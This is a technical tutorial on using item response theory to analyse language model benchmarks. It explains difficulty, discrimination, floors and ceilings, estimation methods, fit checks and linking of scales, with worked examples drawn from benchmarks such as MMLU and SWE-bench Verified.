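# Item difficulty, discrimination and characteristic curves in language model benchmarks

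## What an item characteristic curve shows

An item characteristic curve plots the probability of answering a single test question correctly against the test-taker's general ability. Psychologists and statisticians developed these curves in the mid-twentieth century for human examinations, and since about 2016 researchers have also fitted them to machine learning systems. Today the test-takers are often language models, and the questions are the tasks in a benchmark, a fixed collection that developers use to compare models. The curve's position along the horizontal axis shows how hard the task is, and its steepness shows how well the task separates weaker models from stronger ones.

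A benchmark result is usually one number, the share of tasks solved. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks, for an accuracy of 60%. Model X solves the 60 that most other models also solve. Model Y fails on 20 of those but solves 20 that hardly any other model can. Nobody can tell from accuracy alone whether Y has a skill that the other models lack, whether its training data contained the answers to some hard tasks, or whether Y was right on some of the easy tasks and the answer key is wrong.

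A task's average solve rate does not show which models solved it. Suppose only one model in ten solves a task. The task is simply hard if those are the best models in the pool, but if they are a mix of strong and weak models, ability has little to do with solving it and the task may be faulty. *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, 2016) used this case to argue that an average error rate describes a task poorly.

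### Items, the response matrix and ability

Each task or question in a benchmark is an item, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The response matrix is the table of these scores, with one row per model and one column per item. A model's accuracy is the mean of its row, and an item's solve rate is the mean of its column. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, uses a matrix of 50 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and 100 items. The matrix looks random in its original order. When its rows and columns are sorted by their totals, right answers are most common in one corner and become rarer toward the opposite one. This gradient makes it plausible to place all the models and items along a single line. Noisy data, or models with very different strengths, can hide the gradient.

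A model's estimated position on that line is its ability, written $\theta$ (theta). Analysts can't observe ability directly, so they infer both it and the curves from the response matrix, using a family of statistical models called item response theory (IRT). The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 5 to every model's ability and every item's difficulty would leave each predicted probability unchanged. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention, commonly so that the test-takers' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.2 is then 1.2 standard deviations above that group's average. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 2 is not twice as able as a model at 1, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10.

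Accuracy can be a poor guide to ability, as an early experiment in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) shows. The researchers gave people pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They used an easier and a harder set of 90 pairs each, with nearly 1,000 usable respondents per set. After fitting curves to the human answers, they placed a neural network on the human scale. On contradictions, its accuracy was 88% in the easier set and 79% in the harder set, but its estimated ability was similar in both, at 1.54 and 1.78, above roughly 94% and 96% of the people. On the easier implications, its accuracy was 96.5% but its ability was −0.13, slightly below the average person, because nearly everybody solves those pairs. The comparison is slightly inexact because the accuracies cover all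 the pairs with a given label, while the abilities are based only on the pairs that passed the researchers' checks of fit.

The probability on the vertical axis is more tangible for models than for people. A person may remember a question from the first attempt, but a language model that samples its answers at random can attempt the same item a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the share of successes then estimates the probability directly. With a hundred runs and a true probability of one half, the standard error is 0.05. Where the matrix holds only one run per cell, it is safer to read the height of the curve as the share of models at that ability that would solve the item.

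### From one parameter to four

The simplest curve is that of the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter logistic model:

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\theta - b))}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals $b$ has a 0.5 probability of answering correctly. One unit higher the probability is 0.73, two units higher it is 0.88, and one unit lower it is 0.27. Every item has the same S-shaped curve, and only its position along the ability axis differs. The logarithm of the odds of success is $\theta - b$, so the difference between two models' log-odds on the same item does not depend on $b$. A model one unit above another therefore has 2.7 times the other's odds of success on every item.

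If the Rasch model is correct, models X and Y have the same ability. The number of right answers is then a sufficient statistic, which means it holds all the information about ability that the answers contain, and it makes no difference which items a model answered correctly. Stanford AIMS Lab also proves a converse: among all models in which the probability of a right answer rises with $\theta - b$, only the logistic curve gives the total this property. The chapter concludes that one should check whether the Rasch model fits before trusting an average score. That is too strict for a reader who only wants to know how many tasks a model solved, but it is fair to anyone who treats accuracy as a measure of ability. Y failed easy items and solved hard ones, which is improbable under the Rasch model and is a reason to look at those items.

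Items in real benchmarks rarely share one slope. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) gives each item a second number, its discrimination $a$:

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

The larger $a$ is, the more abruptly the curve climbs around $b$. Three invented items make the effect concrete. Item A has $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, item B has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, and item C has $a = 2$ and $b = 2$. Their probabilities of a right answer are:

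| Item | $a$ | $b$ | $\theta = -1$ | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 1$ | $\theta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

A and B have the same difficulty, but which of them is harder for a model depends on its ability. At an ability of −1, a model has a 38% chance of answering B correctly and a 12% chance of answering A correctly. At an ability of 2, the chances are 73% for B and 98% for A. C's curve is A's moved two units to the right, so C is harder than A for every model. The curves for B and C cross at an ability of about 2.67, and only models above that point find C easier. Under the Rasch model, no two curves cross.

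In the two-parameter model, each right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, $a$, so the ability estimate depends on the sum of these weights instead of the plain total. For a model that solves only A of the three items, the ability that makes its answers most probable is 0.66; for a model that solves only B, it is −0.87. A model that solves only C also gets 0.66, even though C is harder than A. When every model answers the same items, the difficulties affect every estimate in the same way, so solving a harder item earns no extra credit. The difficulties matter once models answer different items, as in the adaptive method of *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025), which gives stronger models harder questions. In the human data of Lalor and colleagues, people with equal totals often had different ability estimates, and some people had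 lower estimates than others with fewer right answers.

Psychometricians disagree about whether to allow this second parameter. A one-unit gap in ability multiplies the odds of success by 7.4 on item A and by 1.65 on item B, so a unit of ability doesn't mean the same thing on every item. Followers of Rasch therefore discard items until a single slope fits. Their opponents reply that this throws away information about which items discriminate. Someone auditing a benchmark usually wants that information, so the two-parameter curve is the better starting point for an audit.

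Two more numbers deal with the ends of the curve. A weak model that picks at random among four options will still be right a quarter of the time, so the curve should level off at 0.25 instead of 0. At the other end, even the best model may fail on an ambiguous question, or give a right answer that the grading program rejects. The floor $c$ and the ceiling $d$ are the probabilities that the curve approaches at very low and very high ability:

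$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

This is the four-parameter model. Setting $d = 1$ gives the three-parameter model (3PL), and also setting $c = 0$ gives the two-parameter one. Unlike the usual 3PL, *Evaluation Examples are not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) fixes the floor $c$ at 0 and lets the ceiling $d$, which it calls feasibility, vary. Its example is the question "who was the first president", where the expected answer is Rajendra Prasad, the first president of India. Even a very able model has to guess which country the question is about.

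Researchers estimate the floor from the data, and it can differ from the odds of blind guessing. People in the experiment by Lalor and colleagues chose among three labels, which suggests a floor near 0.33. But the estimated floor did not differ significantly from 0 for any item the researchers kept. Most of those items were easy, so perhaps too few respondents were weak enough to reveal a floor.

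With floor and ceiling in place, difficulty no longer marks the point of even chances. Write $L$ for the logistic fraction $1/(1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b)))$, so that $P = c + (d - c)L$. The slope of the curve at any ability is then

$$\frac{dP}{d\theta} = a(d - c)\,L(1 - L)$$

The product $L(1 - L)$ reaches its maximum of 1/4 when $L = 1/2$, which happens at $\theta = b$. The steepest slope is therefore $a(d - c)/4$, and the height of the curve at that point is $(c + d)/2$, halfway between floor and ceiling. The curve for item A rises at most 0.5 per unit of ability, and the curve for item B at most 0.125.

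For a four-option question with $c = 0.25$ and $d = 1$, the probability of a correct answer at $\theta = b$ is 0.625, not 0.5. The probability reaches 0.5 at a lower $\theta$, about 0.35 units below $b$ if $a = 2$, so reading difficulty from that point makes the item seem easier than its $b$ indicates. On a true-or-false question with a floor of 0.5, the curve stays above 0.5, and its height at $b$ is 0.75. The floor also flattens the curve, so with the same $a$, the four-option question's curve is only three quarters as steep as it would be without guessing.

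The original papers use $\gamma$ (gamma) for different parameters. Rodriguez and colleagues use it for discrimination, while Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, use it for the floor and write discrimination as $\alpha$.

### What the curves assume

All these formulas assume that one ability accounts for a model's chances on every item. The assumption would fail on a benchmark that mixes mathematics and coding if one model were good at mathematics and poor at coding and another were the reverse, because no single ranking of the models would hold on all items. It can fail even in a narrow task. Lalor and colleagues found three separate abilities in their sentence pairs, one for each label, and had to analyse the labels separately. Hofmann and colleagues got better results from a separate single-ability scale for each of six well-known benchmarks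 than from one common scale or from statistical models with several abilities.

A further assumption is that a model's answers are independent given its ability, so learning that it solved one item should not change the odds that it solves the next. Several questions about the same passage violate this assumption, since a model that misreads the passage will tend to miss them all. A shared prompt template that suits some models also violates it. Lalor and colleagues add that different test-takers must answer independently. This is harder to assume for models than for people. For example, the 90 rows in the matrix of Vania and colleagues come from only 18 models, each at five stages of its training.

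The curves must also rise, meaning that more ability should never lower the chance of a right answer. Hofmann and colleagues enforce this by allowing only positive values of $a$. Rodriguez and colleagues permit negative values, because an item that strong models miss and weak models solve is probably flawed. The logistic formula also requires a particular symmetrical S shape, so a bad fit may mean only that the true curve has another shape. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a looser version of the Rasch model that keeps the difference $\theta - b$ but estimates the curve from the data, requiring only that it never falls. If this version fits well where the Rasch model fits badly, the logistic shape caused the bad fit, and ability and difficulty can still be measured on a common scale.

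### Where the method comes from

Classical test theory, the older approach in human testing, uses a person's total score as the measure. This works when everyone answers the same items, but the statistical review *Item Response Theory* (2021) explains that it is weaker, and sometimes impossible to apply, when different people get different items. Frederic Lord and Bert Green began work on the alternative, item response theory, at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, in the 1950s, according to Carlson and von Davier (2013) in the *ETS R&D Scientific and Policy Contributions Series*. The two-parameter model goes back to Lord in 1952 and to the statistician Allan Birnbaum in 1968. Early versions used the cumulative normal curve; the logistic curve has nearly the same shape and was much easier to compute. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, independently developed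 the one-parameter model and published it in 1960. He wanted to compare people in a way that did not depend on which items they had answered. The methods spread in the late 1970s and 1980s, when personal computers let ordinary practitioners do the calculations, and later became important in admission tests such as the SAT and the GRE.

Machine learning researchers adopted the curves much later. A first trial used only random forests, classifiers that pool the votes of many decision trees, and found, unsurprisingly, that forests with more trees had higher ability. In 2016, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues extended this to 128 classifiers from 15 families, treating each data point as an item, and later published a journal version, *Item response theory in AI* (2019). Also in 2016, Lalor, Wu and Yu applied the method to language processing, fitting the curves to people's answers. By 2021 there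 were enough systems to use their answers instead. Rodriguez and colleagues used 161 systems and 11,873 questions from the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and found that rankings by ability were more consistent than rankings by accuracy across small samples of questions. Vania and colleagues put 29 datasets on one scale to find which could still separate the strongest models of the time. They found that HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, could, while SNLI, from which Lalor, Wu and Yu took their sentence pairs, largely could not. *Item Response Theory for Natural Language Processing*, a 2024 conference tutorial by Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, noted a recent rise in such work. In 2025, Hofmann and colleagues fitted two-parameter curves to the results of 102 language models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*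 (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reported such curves alongside raw accuracy for a new benchmark of logical proofs.

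## Fitting the curves from models' answers

Fitting an item's curve requires each model's answer to that item, but most leaderboards publish only one total score per model. The first step is therefore to find or produce those answers. Estimation comes fairly late, because simple counts and a rough plot already show a good deal about an item.

### Collecting the answers

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduced OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models. Each record stores the original question separately from the prompt the model received, along with the model's settings and one or more scores. The *Data* chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook lists 84 benchmarks, 69 of them with full response matrices. For many other benchmarks, only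 the questions are public, so the analyst has to run the models and record the answers.

The same items can produce different matrices. Stanford AIMS Lab holds 120 versions of its 84 benchmarks because many of them come with several scoring rules or prompt formats. In BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, a model's score on the same items depends on which of two prompt formats it gets. An analyst should store the prompt template, sampling temperature, number of attempts, available tools and scoring rule along with the answers, and should not mix conditions within one matrix. For coding agents, each row is a language model together with its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools, prompts and retries, so the estimated ability is that of the combination and not of the model alone.

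If a model was never run on a problem, its cell in the matrix should stay empty. LiveCodeBench keeps adding programming problems, and its matrix of 72 models and 1,055 problems is only 88.8% full because the older models were never run on the newer problems. Scoring those gaps as wrong would make the newer problems look harder than they are. If an agent attempted a task but produced nothing, a 0 is reasonable.

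Published files can also be wrong. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 168 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues whose organisers release task-by-task results. He compared the overall solve rate, where a run reported one, with the rate in its task-level file, and found two broken files. One marked every task as unsolved, although the run's reported rate was 69.6%. If he had kept the two runs, strong agents would have appeared to fail tasks that much weaker ones solved, and many curves would have been too flat.

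### Choosing the models

An item's curve can be estimated only over the range of ability that the pool covers. If every model in the pool solves an item, the data show that it is easy for them but not how easy, and the estimated difficulty goes towards minus infinity. If no model solves it, the estimate goes towards plus infinity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) warns that small pools make this more likely, but it can also happen with a wide pool. The 166 runs that Bulut kept had solve rates from 0.4% to 79.2%, and 27 of the 500 tasks still went unsolved. Such items are best left out of the fit and listed separately as too easy or too hard for the pool.

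The number of rows can overstate the evidence. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers, but Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that it adds no independent test-taker. Repeated attempts should go into one row, as a count or a share of successes. Fine-tuned versions of one base model are not fully independent either, since they tend to share its mistakes. For example, if 60 rows consist of 20 families of three, and relatives' answers to an item still correlate at 0.8 after accounting for ability, the usual formula for clustered samples implies that the rows carry about as much information as 60/(1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 23, independent models.

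Near-copies are usually easy to spot because they give the same wrong answers far more often than other pairs of models with similar accuracy. The analyst can keep one model from each group of near-copies. The analyst can also remove one developer's models at a time and check whether the item statistics change. The OpenEval researchers did this with 122 models and 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and found the statistics relatively stable.

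### Two numbers for each item

Before fitting anything, the analyst computes the share of models that solved each item and the item-rest correlation. For item $j$, with $y_{ij}$ the score of model $i$, the latter is

$$r_j = \operatorname{corr}\Big(y_{ij},\ \sum_{k \neq j} y_{ik}\Big)$$

across all models. A clearly positive value means that models which do well on the rest of the benchmark also tend to solve this item. A value near zero or below it is a reason to read the item. The sum leaves out item $j$ because any item correlates with a total that contains it. In a benchmark of ten items answered purely at random, each would have a correlation of about 0.32 with the full total. With 567 random items the figure would be only 0.04, so the correction matters mostly for short tests.

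*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports solve rates and correlations for 567 items of MMLU, using 66 models from before November 2023, and for 1,000 items of its successor, MMLU-Pro, using 72 models from after June 2024. Many MMLU-Pro items were very easy for the newer models, although the designers had meant the test to be harder than MMLU. A smaller share of MMLU-Pro items had low correlations, which fits the designers' aim of reducing noise. This difference held in most difficulty bands when the researchers compared items with similar solve rates, but the different sets of models may explain part of it.

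With 66 models, the correlation for an item unrelated to ability has a standard error of about 0.12, so anything between −0.24 and 0.24 is compatible with zero. Correlations are especially uncertain for very easy and very hard items. If 64 of 66 models solve an item, its correlation depends almost entirely on which two failed.

### Drawing a rough curve

A binned curve shows the relationship that the item-rest correlation summarizes, without assuming a formula for it. The analyst sorts the models by their score on the other items, divides them into equal groups and plots the share of each group that solved the item. As an example, OpenEval sorts the 66 models into six bins for each of three MMLU items. The curve for item 496, which has an item-rest correlation of 0.84, rises overall from the weakest bin to the strongest. Items 55 and 374 have correlations near or below zero, and some models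 that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these items than weaker models.

Each bin holds 11 models. The standard error of a share $p$ in a bin is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/11}$, which reaches 0.15 when $p$ is one half. The difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 0.21, so a dip from 0.6 to 0.4 between neighbouring bins could easily be due to chance. A steady climb across all six bins is much harder to attribute to chance. Three bins of 22 models would cut the largest standard error to 0.11, but they could hide a real dip in the middle.

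The correlation of 0.84 is close to the maximum for an item scored right or wrong. If the other scores followed a normal distribution, even an item that every model in the upper half solved and every model in the lower half failed would reach only about 0.80. Chance could explain the excess in a sample of 66. The excess may also hint that the models' scores were flatter or more clustered than a normal curve, which matters for some of the estimators below.

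### Fixing the scale

Fitting means finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make the observed answers most probable. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, there is no single best set. Besides shifting all abilities and difficulties by a number $m$, one can divide both by a positive number $s$ and multiply every slope by $s$:

$$\theta^* = \frac{\theta - m}{s}, \qquad b^* = \frac{b - m}{s}, \qquad a^* = s\,a$$

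If the unit of ability doubles in size, item A's slope of 2 becomes 4 with no change in the item. The product $a(\theta - b)$ stays the same, and so does every predicted probability.

Takayama and Shimizu describe two ways to fix the scale. One sets the averages of the items' log slopes and intercepts to zero. The other applies the usual mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 to a reference group of models. Under the second convention, adding ten strong new models to the reference group lowers every item's difficulty, although no item has changed. Fits compared over time should therefore use the same reference group.

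Reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and slope also leaves the predictions unchanged, but it ranks the worst model first. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, rule out this reversal by forbidding negative slopes. As a result, an item with a wrong answer key, whose true curve falls as ability rises, tends to get a slope of zero and looks merely uninformative. Its item-rest correlation is still negative, which is one more reason to compute that correlation first.

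Software packages also differ in notation. Qu and colleagues write $a\theta + b$, so a larger $b$ means an easier item, and the difficulty as defined here is $-b/a$. Takayama and Shimizu multiply the slope by 1.702, so a slope of 1 in their notation is about 1.7 in the formulas above.

### Estimating abilities and curves together

Joint maximum likelihood alternates between estimating the items' curves and the models' abilities. It starts from rough abilities and fits each item's curve by an ordinary logistic regression of the item's column on ability. It then holds the curves fixed, re-estimates each model's ability from its row, rescales the estimates, and repeats until little changes. Because ability and slope multiply each other, the procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best one, so it is wise to run it from several starting points.

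Statisticians' more fundamental objection to joint maximum likelihood estimation (JMLE) is that errors in the item estimates do not average out as the sample grows, because every new test-taker brings another unknown ability. Glas, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, traces this problem to a 1948 result by Neyman and Scott. According to the course module *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, the slope estimates are affected most. The bias matters less for benchmarks than for school tests because it shrinks as the number of items grows. In the Rasch model, the estimated difficulties are too spread out by a factor of roughly $J/(J-1)$ for $J$ items, an excess of about 5% for a test of 20 items and 0.2% for a benchmark of 500.

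Marginal maximum likelihood avoids the problem by not estimating individual abilities while it fits the items. As Briggs, in *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM*, explains, it averages over a distribution of ability in the population instead. With $g(\theta)$ for that distribution, usually a standard normal one, the quantity to maximise is

$$L = \prod_i \int \prod_j P_j(\theta)^{y_{ij}}\,\big(1 - P_j(\theta)\big)^{1 - y_{ij}}\; g(\theta)\, d\theta$$

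The usual algorithm replaces the integral with a grid of ability values. Given the current curves, it computes how probable each grid value is for each model. It then refits every curve to the answers, weighting each grid value by its probability for each model, and repeats both steps. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* gives a short program for the Rasch case, where the second step adjusts each item's difficulty until the expected number of right answers equals the observed number. The abilities are computed last, as averages over the grid.

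This method can fail to converge on large benchmarks. Qu and colleagues took results for 2,211 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and ran mirt, a standard R package for marginal maximum likelihood, on six test suites. mirt did not converge on the four largest, which had between 1,192 and 12,032 items. Their own method is a fast form of joint estimation. At each step, it replaces the likelihood with a simpler quadratic function and solves a least-squares problem. It ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest competitor, but they have not yet derived error bounds for its estimates.

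Bayesian methods add prior distributions, which describe what values are plausible before seeing the data. Slopes need them most. When every model above some ability solves an item and every model below it fails, the likelihood keeps rising as the slope grows, and the best-fitting slope is infinite. This happens easily in a small pool of models. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests a lognormal prior with parameters 0 and 0.5, which has a median of 1. If 0.5 is the standard deviation on the log scale, 95% of the prior lies between about 0.4 and 2.7. That may be too narrow for some benchmarks. Bulut found a median slope of 2.3 on SWE-bench Verified, at about the 95th percentile of this prior, so with few models the prior would greatly lower most of the slope estimates. The prior also excludes negative slopes. Cross-validation, which tests several strengths of prior on answers held back from the fit,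 is a better way to choose the strength than relying on a default.

The quickest Bayesian estimate is the single most probable set of values. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead draws thousands of sets in proportion to their probability. In its simplest form, it repeatedly proposes a small random change to the current values and accepts or rejects the change according to how it affects their probability. The spread of the draws gives an uncertainty for every slope and difficulty, but MCMC takes a lot of computing time. The draws also need checking. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) checks the agreement between separate chains of draws, the effective number of independent draws and the number of numerical failures, and all its benchmarks passed.

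Variational inference approximates the full distribution with the closest match from a simpler family, which replaces sampling with a much faster optimisation. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) found it orders of magnitude faster than MCMC and equally accurate. Qu and colleagues found that py-irt, a variational package in Python, gave substantially less accurate estimates than the other methods in their simulations, and left it out of their tests on real benchmarks. The two results come from different software and data, and the speed and accuracy of one implementation are not a reliable guide to those of another.

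A neural estimator trains a network to produce the abilities and item parameters together. Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, developed PSN-IRT, a neural estimator for language model benchmarks. As published, it gives single values without uncertainty. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, approximates the uncertainty of the abilities and difficulties from the trained network's last layer, without retraining. Without uncertainty estimates, a user can't tell a steep item from one whose slope the data barely constrain.

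### Choosing the number of parameters

A model with more parameters always fits the data in hand at least as well, so the question is whether the improvement is worth the extra parameters. The likelihood-ratio test takes twice the gain in log-likelihood and compares it with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of added parameters. AIC and BIC are scores that charge for each parameter, and lower is better:

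$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\log L + k \log n$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of observations.

Bulut compared the Rasch and two-parameter models on the 473 SWE-bench Verified tasks that at least one run had solved. The two-parameter model had a lower AIC (50,663 against 53,181) and a lower BIC (53,607 against 54,656). These figures imply that its 472 extra slope parameters increased 2 × log-likelihood by about 3,460, more than the added penalty of 944 in AIC or about 2,410 in BIC.

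This BIC counts the 166 runs as the observations. If $n$ were instead the 78,518 cells of the matrix, the penalty would be about 5,320 and the Rasch model would have the better BIC. Psychometric software generally counts test-takers, while general regression software often counts cells, so a report of BIC should state which it used. The choice of model hardly affected the ranking of the agents, since abilities from the two models correlated at 0.995. It matters a great deal for studying the items, because the Rasch model doesn't estimate a separate slope for each one.

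Floors are harder to justify from data, because most pools contain few models weak enough to reveal one. The likelihood-ratio test also rejects a floor of zero too rarely, because zero lies at the edge of the permitted range. For multiple-choice items, fixing the floor at the chance rate or giving it a tight prior is often safer than estimating it freely for each item.

### Checking the fit and the single ability

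The most direct check is to hide some answers, fit the curves to the rest and predict the hidden ones. Of the hidden answers given a probability near 0.7 of being correct, about 70% should be correct. The choice of what to hide depends on the intended use. Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes hiding random answers, whole models, whole items, and models released after a cut-off date. Hiding random answers is the easiest test, because the fit has already used other answers by the same model and to the same item. To test whether the curves hold for new models, the analyst fits the item parameters on some models and keeps them fixed, then estimates a new model's ability from some of its answers and predicts the rest. Plotting each fitted curve over its binned points shows which items cause poor predictions.

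The same approach tests whether one ability is enough. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses answers from 81 language models to 398 items from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. It fits IRT models with one to ten abilities to 80% of the answers and compares them on the hidden 20%, over five random splits. For the main comparison, between one ability and three, it also repeats the fit from twenty starting points, because a difference between the two IRT models might otherwise reflect only a poor run of the optimiser.

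Residual correlations help to locate the problem. The analyst subtracts the predicted probability from each answer and correlates these residuals between pairs of items. If a single ability explains the answers, the correlations should be close to zero. A benchmark of 500 items has 124,750 pairs, so many correlations will be large by chance, and only groups of related items deserve attention. Factor analysis searches for such groups systematically. In MMLU-Pro, the OpenEval researchers found four main factors that looked like kinds of reasoning and recall rather than school subjects, though they used GPT-5 to write the first draft of the labels. In a deduction task from the older bAbI benchmark, the items were grouped by their expected answer.

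Collections that combine several benchmarks are more likely to fail the test. *Messier* (2026), a corpus of results for AI agents, fits a separate one-parameter model to each of five groups of results: programming, research and reasoning, enterprise workflows, graphical interfaces, and function calling. The resulting model rankings do not share a common order, so it is better to fit each group separately.

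### When the estimates fail

Good predictions do not guarantee accurate item parameters, because quite different slopes can predict the same few answers almost equally well. Testing the parameters requires artificial data with known true values. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) generated such data under three common IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language model benchmarks. They compared marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and the neural pseudo-Siamese estimator, the type that includes PSN-IRT. Across 18,000 simulation conditions, they recorded whether each method could finish and how well it recovered the language models' ranking, their predicted performance and the items' characteristics.

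No method was reliable in all conditions. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the scalable ones could finish but gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities were far from normally distributed. Bulut cites the simulation as evidence that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well.

A calculation with the three invented items from the previous section shows why 30 is so few. Item A has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0, item B has a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0, and item C has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2. The table gives approximate standard errors in the best case, where the abilities are known exactly and follow a standard normal distribution.

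| Item | Estimate | 30 models | 100 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | slope | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| A | difficulty | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| B | slope | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| B | difficulty | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| C | slope | 1.18 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| C | difficulty | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

With 30 models, the slopes of A and B differ by less than two standard errors, although one is four times the other. The slope of item C is even less certain, because only about two of the 30 models would solve it. With 100 models, the difference between the slopes of A and B is fairly clear, but the estimate of C's slope is still imprecise.

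The shape of the ability distribution also affects the fit. If the models form a weak cluster and a strong one, an item whose difficulty lies in the gap has almost no data where its curve rises, so very different slopes fit equally well. Marginal maximum likelihood with a normal ability distribution also wrongly assumes that some models lie in the gap. Real pools do depart from the normal shape. For example, the abilities in *Messier* have a skewness of −0.98, which means a long tail of weak agents.

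In their simulations, however, Qu and colleagues found their fast method at least comparable in accuracy to the alternatives. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems that 140 models had attempted, its difficulty estimates generally rose with the human-assigned levels, and its ability estimates rose with the models' release dates. Both comparisons check the order of items or models, which is easier to recover than slopes. Qu and colleagues' speed tests used 2,211 models, far more than the small pools in which Jiang and colleagues found failures, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An auditor with 60 models and 500 items has little need for the extra speed and can usually run MCMC, which also estimates uncertainty. With thousands of models and items, a fast estimator may be the only practical choice.

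Using the probability that each model assigns to the correct option, where available, can improve item estimates from a small pool of models. Takayama and Shimizu replaced the zeros and ones in the matrix with these probabilities. In their simulations, adding models with probability scores improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding models with right-or-wrong scores. This result assumes that both kinds of score have the same expected value. On real MMLU data from two sources, they found systematic shifts in ability between the evaluation protocols. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and for models that reason at length before answering, the probability of the next word is not the probability of a correct final answer.

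Jiang and colleagues recommend that analysts simulate data from their own fitted model to check how well it recovers known parameters. The analyst treats the estimated abilities and item parameters as the truth, generates many artificial matrices of the same size, refits the model to each one and compares the new estimates with the values that produced the data. If steep items often get flat estimates, the original slopes cannot support decisions about single items. Bulut followed this advice with 160 artificial leaderboards resembling the SWE-bench data. The estimated difficulties correlated with the true ones at 0.96, and the abilities at 0.99, even though each leaderboard had only about 27 to 54 runs. His model gave every task the same slope and drew the abilities from normal distributions, so the check supports his difficulty estimates and rankings but does not test the recovery of slopes.

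## Reading difficulty from the curve's location

An item's difficulty, $b$, is the ability at which its curve is halfway between its floor and ceiling. The scale's zero and unit usually come from the models in the fit, so $b$ measures difficulty relative to those models. Two items from separate fits can both have $b = 1.5$ and differ greatly in difficulty unless the fits share a scale.

### Difficulty and the share of correct answers

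The share of models that solve an item also depends on the pool, and no simple shift can correct for this. Of the three invented items, A has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0, B has a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0, and C has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2. Suppose the first pool has 100 models at each of the abilities −1, 0 and 1. A year later, 100 stronger models have replaced the weakest 100, so the second pool has 100 models at each of 0, 1 and 2.

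| Item | Share correct, first pool | Share correct, second pool | $b$, first fit | $b$, second fit alone | $b$, second fit after linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 79% | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 62% | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 5% | 21% | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A and B look equally hard in the first pool, but A looks much easier in the second. In a weak pool with abilities of −2, −1 and 0, the shares would be 21% for A and 38% for B, so A would look harder even though the items are the same in all three pools. For this reason, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* warns that its solve rates for MMLU and MMLU-Pro are not comparable, since they come from different sets of models.

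The difficulties also move if the analyst fits the second pool alone and sets its mean ability to 0. But they all move by the same amount, and the 200 models that appear in both pools show what that amount is. These models had abilities of 0 and 1 in the first fit and have −1 and 0 in the second. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty in the second fit puts the items back where they were. If the two fits also use different units, the conversion needs a second constant:

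$$b_{\text{old}} = s\,b_{\text{new}} + m$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the shared models' abilities in the old fit divided by that in the new one, and $m$ is the shift that makes their average abilities agree. The same formula converts abilities, while slopes are divided by $s$. Psychometricians call this conversion linking. If two groups share no models, anchor items that both groups answered can link the fits instead.

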